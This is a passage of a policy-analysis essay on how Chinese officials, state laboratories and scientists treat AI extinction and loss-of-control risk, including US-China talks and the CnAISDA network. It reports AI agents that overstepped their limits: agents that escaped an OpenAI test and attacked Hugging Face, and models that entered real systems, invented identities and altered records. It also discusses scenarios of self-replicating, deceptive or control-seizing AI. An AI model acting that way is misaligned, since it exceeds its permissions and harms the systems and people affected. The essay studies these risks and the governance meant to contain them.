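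At the World Internet Conference of November 2025, which the CAC organises, an expert committee published a report, co-led by Zeng, on risks to international security "and even human survival". The experts proposed emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and withdrawing models. Concordia AI found that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. These omissions are equally consistent with a government that plays down bad news and one whose leaders were not very interested.

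Several cases count against the explanation. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI might threaten human survival. The state let him say this at its most important AI event of the year. In September 2026 a CAC official told state television that a risk of "extreme loss of control" was becoming apparent. China News Service also reported the official's list of dangers. Two months later *Qiushi* printed its article on an intelligence explosion that could threaten humanity. *Qiushi*'s readers are mostly Party members, but anyone can read it.

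State media may be more careful about tone than about subject. On 28 October 2026 a newspaper of the Xinhua news agency published *AI越界警示* (Hu Naying, 2026), an article on AI systems that overstep their limits. Hu, an official at CAICT, had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai the year before. The article describes models that entered real systems, invented identities and altered records, then calls for an "objective" view of the risk and sets out what government and industry should do. Extinction is hard to present alongside a plan in this way, since nobody has a convincing plan for it.

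That interpretation rests on very few articles. To test it properly, researchers would need a censorship order that singled out extinction warnings, or a comparison of how often censors delete those warnings and other criticism of AI. Without such evidence, a dislike of gloomy news could be a minor reason for the silence but is unlikely to be the main one.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed official estimates

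Critics can reply that officials no longer consider the danger remote. CAICT made its ranking eight months before agents escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, and models have improved a great deal since the ranking. The Straits Times concluded in September 2026 that the Chinese authorities regard the possibility of AI escaping human oversight as "serious enough to plan for". It cited the CAC's May guidelines on agents, which tell developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and list "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

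The CAC official's remarks on television are good evidence for this reply. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, named five main challenges, according to *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (TMTPost, 2026). The second was that leaps in ability were overturning traditional approaches to security and that "extreme loss-of-control risk" was becoming apparent (极端失控风险显现). That is hard to reconcile with CAICT's earlier view that loss of control was unlikely in the near term. But Wang did not explain what "extreme" meant, and the other four challenges were unreliable output, fast-changing applications, misuse and foreign technological hegemony.

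Hu's article is the closest thing to a revision by CAICT itself. CAICT had reproduced some of the reported incidents in its own tests and found that certain advanced models, under particular conditions, exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. Hu wrote that such incidents show a gap between AI's abilities and its safeguards, but do not prove that AI is generally out of control or conscious. Hu recommended independent testing of highly autonomous models before release, and again after any major update or extension of a model's permissions.

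Under CAICT's method, these findings should raise the risk's priority. Misbehaviour that testers can reproduce in current models is likely and technologically mature, and if it also has serious consequences, it meets the definition of a high priority. Hu handled the problem by calling the behaviour "overstepping" (行为越界) and discussing it separately from loss of control. Officials can then treat rogue agents as urgent without changing their estimate of the risk of extinction. The most serious harm Hu mentions is to production and people's physical safety, once agents control robots and other machines.

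A week earlier, on 20 October, CAICT's vice-president Ao Li told a finance forum in Beijing that AI risk was shifting from "saying the wrong thing" to "doing the wrong thing" and had begun to cause real economic losses, 凤凰网 reports. Ao said safeguards could reduce the risk to an acceptable level but never to zero, and insurance could turn the rest into a cost that companies can measure and manage. Since September, CAICT and the insurer PICC had been testing such insurance with one company's AI "digital employee".

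Ao warned that many industries now depend on a few similar models, so a single flaw could harm all of them at once, and that a model's behaviour changes so quickly between versions that a safety assessment soon goes out of date. Both points undermine the idea that the state can easily govern AI. But an official who proposes insurance as the last part of the safety system is thinking about expensive accidents rather than human extinction, because insurance works only if somebody survives to make a claim and somebody else can pay it.

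Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also had more familiar dangers in mind that September. Hengesbaugh notes that Chen's article began with the benefits of AI and only later turned to controls. In the passage on legal safeguards that Hengesbaugh quotes, Chen calls for faster legislation on AI research and use. He names algorithm security, data protection, ethics and privacy as the prominent issues, and data theft and harmful information as the crimes to punish.

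Of the official and semi-official texts published since July 2026, only Framework 3.0 and the *Qiushi* article raise human survival, and neither asks anyone to slow down. The others show that officials now expect serious trouble from AI agents sooner than they once did, but still expect tests, permissions, laws and insurance to contain it. CAICT does not appear to have published a new ranking. If it does, where it places loss of control in AGI will better indicate its view of the scientists' warnings than where it places misbehaving agents.

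## The view that rivalry with the United States keeps extinction off the official page

Chinese officials may expect trouble from AI agents and still have a reason to keep the word "extinction" out of their documents. Many of the best-known warnings come from American companies, and some of the people who issue them also ask Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. On this view, Chinese officials avoid extinction language because they think it would strengthen the argument for holding China back.

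### What an official warning might cost

Extinction is the one harm that could justify almost any restriction. If the State Council said in a plan that advanced AI might kill everyone, American negotiators could quote it and ask why Chinese laboratories still let anyone download their strongest models, or why China objects to limits on chips. A promise to prevent loss of control commits a government to much less, because each government can make it about its own systems without accepting that anyone has to stop.

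The suspicion starts with US restrictions on selling its most advanced AI chips to China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel, which reported in July 2026 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. If both countries signed a treaty to halve the computing power they use for training, the United States would still have five times as much as China, and the treaty would protect its lead.

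A freeze on what models can do would disadvantage China less than a freeze on computing power. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Stanford report that put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular benchmark in March 2026. If both sides had stopped there, China would have been nearly level. The fear that a freeze would keep China behind is therefore a much stronger objection to limits on computing power than to limits on dangerous abilities, such as the red lines that scientists drew up in Beijing.

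Sovereignty is a further concern. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing won't put at risk after years of catching up. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes how Washington used export rules in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, because foreign adversaries might get around its safeguards. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that a country without its own advanced AI can suddenly lose access to the technology.

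Some Americans openly link AI safety to pressure on China. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China: Targeted Dialogue, Maximum Pressure*, McGuire calls for tighter export controls, which he thinks would make Beijing take AI safety seriously. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* mentions a Chinese state media article that accuses the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. McGuire's proposal makes that accusation easier to believe.

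### The September dispute over pacing

Dario Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September 2026. He called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", a coordinated slowdown in the most advanced AI, and said it would "require cooperation with China". The heads of OpenAI and xAI, two of Anthropic's main rivals, quickly endorsed the idea.

In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted action against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes his aim of keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible".

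A defender of the essay could say that a large lead gives American companies time to slow down without being overtaken. That makes sense for Washington but offers China very little, because Chinese companies would have to slow down along with their rivals, and the chip controls would slow them further.

The first replies came on Monday 14 September, when a *Global Times* editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) also quotes the editors' warning that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The editors accepted the danger and used it to argue against export controls.

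The commerce ministry saw the essay as another sign that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan (2026) remarked in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Trump rejected a slowdown the same day.

The *Global Times* also interviewed Chinese researchers, including Liu Shaoshan, who works on AI for robots in Shenzhen. He said that once people describe AI as a technology that determines national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". His argument helps explain why extinction warnings can sound like a bid for power, since a company that claims to be building something so dangerous is also claiming to be as important as an army.

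Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. She had written about existential risk in 2025, so she evidently takes the danger seriously while distrusting an American company that warns of it.

The Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was more restrained. According to Anadolu's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*, he said that AI should serve all of humanity and that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development. He said that "fearmongering", confrontation and vicious competition would disrupt global governance of AI, but he did not say in those remarks that the danger was imaginary.

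TC260 released Framework 3.0, which includes passages on self-improving AI and risks to human survival, on the same Monday. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. The drafters must have finished most of the text before Amodei published, so it wasn't a reply to him. But if rivalry made human survival unmentionable, that Monday would have been an especially awkward day to release the framework.

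The dispute is therefore good evidence that rivalry keeps official documents from calling for a slowdown, but much weaker evidence that it keeps them from mentioning extinction. Chinese officials and state media distrusted the source of the proposal and rejected a slowdown, particularly with chip controls attached.

### Chen Yixin's two essays

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, connects the dangers of AI to foreign rivals more directly than any other senior official discussed here. His ministry runs China's civilian intelligence service and its secret police.

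In April 2025 he published a long essay on national security in *Qiushi*. In its one paragraph on new technology, he named only AI. According to Concordia AI, he described AI's development as "explosive" and accused advanced nations of maliciously trying to stop latecomers from catching up. He also wrote that new technologies could reshape civilisation, the global balance of power and the way states govern society. He called for better risk assessment but did not describe AI escaping control.

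The second essay, published on 13 September 2026 in the cyberspace regulator's journal, was entirely about AI. Chen opened by describing AI as "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers", as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Chen then called innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement.

Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, summarises the six risks that Chen listed:

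- threats to political and ideological security, such as mass-produced rumours
- faster and more automated cyberattacks
- espionage and data leaks
- American technology controls and alleged monopolies
- decisions by algorithms in the governance of society
- the effects of AI on military operations

Chen illustrated the cyber risk with two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He worried that countries and organisations with such models could find weaknesses quickly and attack critical infrastructure, but he didn't claim that anyone had used either model against China.

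Chen's account is the best evidence that rivalry shapes how officials describe the danger. He argues that powerful AI threatens China because foreigners control it, whereas Yao and Zeng fear that nobody will control it. Chen also counts export controls as an AI risk, so by his reasoning, relaxing them would make AI safer.

But Chen's job is to look for foreign enemies, and he would probably describe any new technology this way. He also put political security first, which fits the view that officials care most about stability. His essays show how one powerful ministry thinks, but TC260 published a very different list of risks a day later.

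### Two years of talks with Washington

If rivalry kept officials from mentioning extreme risks, we would expect them to have been reluctant to discuss those risks with Americans, and at first they were. A former Biden administration official told ChinaTalk that Beijing's initial response to the idea of AI talks was "essentially a cold shoulder", partly because of anger over export controls. Beijing later agreed to talk, after noticing that other countries expected the two powers to show leadership and that talking had little downside.

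The American and Chinese governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in technical detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society, by contrast, says the American team also lacked the necessary technical expertise. Neither organization credits the meeting with real progress. The Carnegie account is the most direct support for the rivalry view in the diplomatic record, though it comes from one side of the talks.

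Six months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries as of mid-2026. The talks then stopped. The same former official says Beijing was not solely to blame, because the second Trump administration began by dismissing AI safety entirely.

The talks revived when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May the Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Washington made no matching announcement, though AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the planned talks among the visit's three most important achievements. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state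 actors", such as terrorists and criminals, an aim both governments can accept without restraining themselves.

Chips also came up during the visit. Washington had reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none by late May. According to Fudan University's account, Beijing disliked the conditions, which included a payment to the American government and testing in the United States, where someone could tamper with the chips. Beijing was evidently unwilling to accept the chips on those terms, which suggests that independence mattered to it at least as much as supply.

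Beijing then began to set conditions for the dialogue. Around the start of September, a post by China Central Television, the state broadcaster, said the two sides should separate a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and Washington should first show that any rules applied equally to American companies. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes the first condition as a sensible starting point. It also cites a Chinese suggestion of "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could cause serious harm. This left room for cooperation, although the broadcaster did not say which abilities would qualify.

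Bessent, who was due to lead the American side, had little enthusiasm for a slowdown. On 8 September he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Chinese critics of Amodei made almost the same argument with the countries reversed.

### What the September summit agreed

Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. Two days later, both governments confirmed they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

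The phrase "super intelligence" doesn't show that either Trump or Xi accepts the scientists' warning. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the phrase instead of "artificial intelligence" for the technology as a whole. That would include a translation app, whereas the superintelligence that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin want to prohibit is much narrower.

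| Meeting | Agreed on AI | Agreed on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing concrete | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Only for nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A new government dialogue | Nothing reported |
| Washington, September 2026 | An incident channel; a dialogue by November | No shared commitment reported |

Thorbecke reports that Xi told Trump that AI "must be kept under human control", the principle he had stated in Shanghai. But the announced results include no shared definition of loss of control, no test for it and no limit on training.

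The incident channel could still help. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese hospital, officials in Washington could explain that nobody had ordered the attack, which might prevent retaliation. But the channel would help only after something had gone wrong, and only if the other side answered. Thorbecke recalls that in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Beijing declined a Pentagon call on an existing crisis line.

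Before the meeting, the Center for American Progress proposed five results. The governments adopted the first, an emergency line for AI. They also set a date for more talks, but not for the working group on pacing that the think tank wanted. They are not known to have agreed on the other three: a definition of a genuine security threat, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint presidential statement about loss of control.

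García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, took the summit as a sign that neither government intends to slow down. By late October, AI Safety in China was explaining new Chinese export controls on AI, so both countries were now imposing restrictions in the name of security. Xi and Trump planned to meet again in China in November, but by early December neither government appeared to have published any commitment on loss of control or an account of the promised dialogue.

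### Why Beijing prefers the United Nations

Chinese diplomats usually say the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance. Every member state has a voice there, so Washington can't write the rules with a few allies and then present them to China. Most member states are also developing countries, which China courts.

Those countries have priorities other than extinction. In July 2026 all 193 UN member states could take part in the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. A Chinese diplomat who wants support from those governments has good reason to offer training and technology, as Xi did in Shanghai, and little reason to talk about extinction.

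China has also created its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit that autumn. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. The Center for American Progress describes the organization as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths that had 24 signatories by then.

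The organisation lets China present itself as the country that shares AI while the United States restricts it. Extinction warnings would fit badly with that message, since a government that says a technology could wipe out humanity will find it harder to promise that technology to everyone. This may be a more important effect of rivalry than any fear of American negotiators, because it gives China a reason to avoid such warnings even when no American is asking for restraint.

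Extinction can still be raised in UN forums, though. Zhang Jun and Zeng Yi gave their warnings about runaway AI and extinction at the Security Council. Concordia AI reports that the World Internet Conference experts, whose report raised human survival, wanted a UN-centred framework for the most advanced AI. Speed is the bigger weakness, because the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027, and AI models may have changed enormously by then.

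### Whether Washington names extinction more often

American officials have no reason to fear American containment, yet they don't appear to write freely about extinction either. This makes the rivalry view less convincing.

Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. It sets up a classified process to identify the most powerful models and asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Asia Society says the tests are mainly about cyberattacks and national security, not AI safety in general. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security with four themes: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Tanner and colleagues do not mention extinction in their summaries of either text.

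At the UN dialogue in Geneva, the American speaker stressed adoption, economic growth and liberty. Trump went further in September 2026, when he called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" and defended the race by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". None of the Chinese officials discussed here has dismissed the possibility so bluntly.

American politicians outside the executive branch are freer to speak than members of China's legislature. Lawmakers besides Representative Beyer called for new rules after two Anthropic researchers warned of extinction. Anyone counting politicians' statements will therefore find more extinction warnings in the United States, even if neither government's own policies mention extinction.

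Official American policy is no more explicit about extinction than Chinese policy, and recent evidence suggests it may be less explicit. TC260 and a *Qiushi* author have both written about threats to human survival. The comparison is a little unfair to the United States, because a presidential order has far more authority than a Chinese technical framework or a journal article. But Xi has also spoken publicly about preventing loss of control, while the American president has mocked the most extreme version of that fear.

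Rivalry could explain why both governments are silent about extinction, since each worries that admitting the danger would help the other. Ordinary caution could also explain it, because officials everywhere prefer to name dangers that an existing agency can manage. Comparing only China and the United States can't separate these explanations. A better test would include governments with no hope of winning the AI race. If their plans mentioned extinction freely, rivalry would be the more likely cause.

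Two facts count against rivalry as the original cause. The State Council left extinction out of its first national AI plan in 2017, five years before Washington imposed its broad controls on AI chips. Chinese diplomats have also spoken more bluntly about the risk abroad than planners have at home, even though foreigners are most likely to use such a warning against China.

The subject has also appeared in Party publications despite the rivalry. In February 2025 Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in a journal managed by the *People's Daily* that existential risks from AI belong on the national security agenda. He later told an audience at Alibaba that the shared danger was a reason to work with the United States.

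## How far the signatories influence policy

The three explanations of the official silence about extinction are that officials have expressed the fear in administrative language, judged it remote or kept it from Washington. All three assume that officials have heard the scientists' warnings. If the warnings had never got beyond academic conferences, that alone would explain the silence.

In July 2024 Yao spoke at the opening ceremony of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang also addressed. Singer and colleagues report that Yao said humans had found a way to create a new and far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." It is hard to tell whether anyone in government did anything differently as a result.

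### Xue Lan's access

Of the four best-known signatories, Xue has the most regular access to officials. He advises the State Council and chairs the science ministry's expert committee on AI. According to ChinaTalk, he has also lectured the Politburo at three study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. None of his lectures was about AI. Only Gao Wen (in 2018) and Zheng Nanning (in 2025) have lectured the Politburo on that subject.

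In an interview with the newsletter Pekingnology, Xue called loss of control the "most concerning" of three kinds of AI risk, ahead of misuse and effects on society. A provincial state broadcaster published his article *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026) on 8 October. In it, he asked for the first working groups at the World AI Cooperation Organization, China's new international body, to cover subjects including preventing loss of control, keeping AI out of the design of weapons of mass destruction and protecting critical infrastructure.

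Xue accompanied the request with praise for Xi's Shanghai speech and criticism of countries that use safety as a cover for technology blockades. He may believe all of it, but advisers also use such language to make proposals easier to accept. He called the shortage of shared safety tests "not an academic question but a question of survival" (生存问题). The Chinese word for survival also appears in the term for existential risk, but his example was AI that finds security flaws on a large scale, not AI that wipes out humanity.

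The article also suggests that Xue is well informed. He evidently wrote it before Xi and Trump met in September, and he expected the first round of talks to prioritize a system for exchanging information about risks from advanced models. The two governments then agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Xue may have helped shape that idea, heard about it from officials, or guessed it, since American think tanks were proposing something similar.

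### What a Politburo lecture can do

On 25 April 2025 Zheng Nanning gave the Politburo an explanatory lecture and "put forth suggestions for work", according to the official summary, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A private audience with China's 24 most senior officials sounds like the best opportunity a worried scientist could have to influence policy.

But lecturers have little freedom. According to ChinaTalk's anonymous author, Party staff choose the expert and work on the text with him, and there can be up to three rehearsals. One professor who lectured in 2013 said he prepared for more than three months. The sessions usually spread the leader's existing views through the system. The same author thinks the Party picks lecturers to deliver what Xi expects rather than their own ideas.

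If so, the choice of lecturer is better evidence about Xi than about Zheng's influence. Zheng specialises in computer vision and has worked on self-driving vehicles and robots. Helen Toner of CSET, writing in DigiChina's forum on the session, took the choice of an "old-school" researcher as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in recent developments such as large language models. She found the published summary very consistent with earlier Party messages.

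More encouragingly, ChinaTalk's author noticed that both scientists who have lectured the Politburo on AI have also written or spoken about its dangers. Zheng had long called AI a double-edged sword and pointed out that technology had caused disasters before. But as recently as 2021, he listed giving machines self-awareness as one of the field's great challenges. TC260 later included self-awareness in its scenario for AI seizing control.

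Three months after the lecture, in his speech at the World AI Conference, Zheng used a single slide to warn about AI that trains itself. Concordia AI, whose staff attended the conference, reports that he also expected hurried deployment to weaken human oversight, even if it gave a company or country a temporary advantage. The published record doesn't show whether he told the Politburo the same thing in April.

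### Laboratories that write tests and standards

State-backed laboratories offer a slower but more easily traced route into policy. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains large models and tests other developers' models for danger. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI. The framework sets red lines and early-warning signs for risks including self-replication, strategic deception and AI research that runs without human control. An accompanying report applied them to 18 leading models. This work gave engineers a way to test for two of the red lines drawn up in Beijing in 2024.

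The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, is known for the "45-degree law", the principle that safety should improve in step with capability, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, publicly praised it that month as a leading Chinese example of thinking on advanced AI safety. The idea suits a planning agency because it resembles Xi's formula of balancing development and security and does not require anyone to stop developing AI.

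Early in 2026 Zhou took charge of the new working group on AI safety standards. In a ChinaTalk conversation that May, Sheehan called Zhou's laboratory one of the organisations in China most concerned about safety. According to China Daily (2025), another of its researchers, Wang Yingchun, wrote on the cyberspace regulator's website that Framework 2.0 was meant to protect national security, social stability and "the long-term survival of humanity". So scientists from a state laboratory help write the standards and explain the regulator's texts to the public. Their influence on priorities has been modest so far, since the list of standards that TC260 published in April 2026 did not name loss of control.

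The laboratory also lacks legal power. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst writing for Asia Society in 2026, found little public evidence that it can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. The laboratory is also a developer, so it would be judging its competitors.

### Geoffrey Hinton in Shanghai

Foreign scientists sometimes reach officials whom Chinese professors rarely meet. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Nobel Prize in physics for work that led to modern AI, appears to have made his first visit to China in July 2025. Before the World AI Conference, he met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Yao and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also attended the meeting. During the conference, Hinton met Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology.

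Hinton told Long that AI posed several kinds of safety risk and must remain under human control. Chen said that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety", which is standard official language. The published summaries do not list the risks they discussed. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, because his public speeches that week were mostly about such dangers.

No policy can be traced to these meetings, and officials receive foreign guests for many reasons. In October 2026 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang discussed AI governance with the Tsinghua business school's advisory board, chaired by Apple's Tim Cook. According to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), Ding invited the guests to support the World AI Cooperation Organization, and they praised China's achievements and promised to stay in the Chinese market.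 Hinton's visit may have mattered more for Yao, who could make his case to a Politburo member beside one of the world's most famous AI scientists.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, another foreign visitor, may have had a more lasting effect. In June 2024 he spoke on a safety panel at the Beijing Academy of AI's annual conference, and several Chinese panellists responded by welcoming the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute.

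### How CnAISDA came about

After Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, several Chinese groups wanted to lead China's version. New institutes opened in Shanghai in July 2024 and in Beijing that September, with Zeng leading the one in Beijing. That month, Zeng also showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Rumours about China's version continued for months without an announcement.

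China was not among the ten founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes, which met in San Francisco in November 2024. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that this was at least partly because China had no such institute. The government therefore had a diplomatic motive to approve one, whether or not it believed AI could cause extinction.

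The China AI Safety and Development Association was founded on 11 February 2025, when it held its launch event in Paris alongside an international AI summit. Its website was online by 6 February. The founding is sometimes dated to June 2025, which is when Singer and colleagues published their study of the association. An earlier website with the same Chinese name dates from September 2024, but it named no people or organisations, and experts in Beijing were still saying that autumn that China had not announced its institute.

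The association has eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works
- the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry

CCID's inclusion is surprising because it had done little work on AI safety. Singer and colleagues think it may be there to advocate for industrial development. The government also avoided choosing among rival institutions by including so many of them.

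No director has been publicly named. Its website lists Yao, Xue, Zeng, Zhou and Wei Kai of CAICT among its experts and gives an address and telephone number at Tsinghua. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, is not listed, but she has been its main public advocate and says the government supported its creation. Huo Fupeng, the NDRC official who praised Zhou's law, was the first official to confirm that support, saying in July 2025 that the institutions had set it up "with the support of the government".

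### What CnAISDA can do

The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, is a useful comparison. The figures in the table come from Singer and colleagues and date from 2025.

| | British institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New organisation inside government | Network of existing institutions |
| Budget | £50 million a year | None of its own |
| Staff | More than 100 full-time | None of its own |
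| Testing | Tests advanced models itself | Leaves testing to its members |
| Main purpose | Research and testing, plus work with other countries | Speaking for China abroad and advising the government |

CnAISDA's first product was a six-point initiative that it handed out in Paris. The English text calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" to identify AI that could bring catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version also mentions catastrophic and existential risks, but asks only for early warning (预警) about such systems, without thresholds. It therefore doesn't require anyone to decide in advance when a model has become too dangerous.

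In July 2025 the association ran a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference, the event's first main session explicitly about AI safety. It also relaunched voluntary company commitments that an industry alliance had issued the previous December. On 18 July 2026 it held a closed workshop in Shanghai on testing and standards for more than 70 Chinese and foreign guests. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that Yao described his team's work on automated safety tests and named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of human thinking as the three main risks.

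These activities consist of meetings and texts. As of late 2026, CnAISDA does not appear to have published a test of a model under its own name. Tsinghua's institute still describes it as a "collaborative network" and a platform for dialogue. Triolo argues that foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute, because China divides the work among laboratories, universities and standards bodies, as it does with semiconductors. That is a fair description of the research, but none of these bodies is known to have the authority to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

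### The World Internet Conference report

Zeng had a more official platform in November 2025, when the CAC's World Internet Conference, China's most prominent forum on internet governance, released the report warning of risks to human survival. Zeng led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, under the safety programme of the conference's specialist committee on AI, and about 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed.

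The paper describes three sources of extreme danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence. According to Concordia AI's summary, the experts wanted countries to agree on which uncontrollable risks could threaten humanity, jointly restrict the use of AI in weapons-related fields, share tools for testing models, and prepare international emergency procedures.

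The report has no legal force and does not state the CAC's position. Outside experts wrote it, but the CAC's own conference published it, which puts it slightly closer to the state than an IDAIS statement. Concordia AI thinks the report could influence the CAC's views. But the official summaries of the conference's main sessions did not mention AI safety, so the report apparently did not set the agenda even at the event where it was released.

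### Ideas that reached official texts

If the scientists influence policy, ideas they express should later appear in official documents. The table lists the most likely examples.

| Idea | Scientists' use | Later official use | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI always under human control | Ethical norms from Xue's committee, September 2021 | Xi's global initiative, October 2023 | Leaders had called for "controllable" AI since 2018 |
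| AI that copies itself and seeks power | Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Researchers in several countries described the same dangers |
| Early warning and emergency response | Venice statement, September 2024; CnAISDA, February 2025 | Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | The State Council's 2017 AI plan already asked for early warning |
| A public good | Report led by Xue, July 2024; Venice statement | Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Xi used the term differently |
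| Risks to human survival and development | World Internet Conference report, November 2025 | Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Commentators on Framework 2.0 also used the phrase |

Specialists disagree most about the phrase "public good". In July 2024 Xue led a report that called AI safety a global public good, and the Venice signatories adopted the phrase that September. When Xi used similar words in April 2025, Scott Singer wrote in DigiChina's forum that the term was "directly borrowed" from statements such as the one in Venice.

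ChinaTalk also considered a link plausible but pointed out two differences. Xi was talking about sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries, while the scientists meant that every country gains when anyone makes AI safer. Xi also said "international" (国际), which Xinhua's translators turned into "global". Unlike a global good, which is for everybody, an international good can be limited to a country's friends. Xi may therefore have taken the phrase from the scientists without adopting their argument.

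The evidence on early warning is less clear. In the same forum, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI found precedents for Xi's wording in the 2021 ethical norms and in the national emergency plan of February 2025. This weakens the claim that Xi took it from Venice or CnAISDA. But Xue's committee wrote the 2021 norms, so they are evidence of a signatory's earlier influence. Xue is also a specialist in emergency management, where monitoring, warning and response are ordinary terms, so he and Xi's drafters could easily have used them without either copying the other.

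The Venice statement can't have shaped Framework 1.0. The Venice meeting ended on 8 September 2024, and TC260 published the already finished Framework the next day. Researchers at a state laboratory in Beijing later quoted both Hinton and the statement when they explained the Framework in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body, according to an earlier Concordia AI newsletter. Their commentary shows that experts inside the system read the scientists' statements and felt free to cite them.

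The most likely case of influence is the principle of human control. Xue chaired the committee that put it into a ministry document, and Xi's initiative repeated it almost word for word. But the ministry chose the committee's members and may itself have suggested the principle.

### Why the scientists may matter less than they seem to

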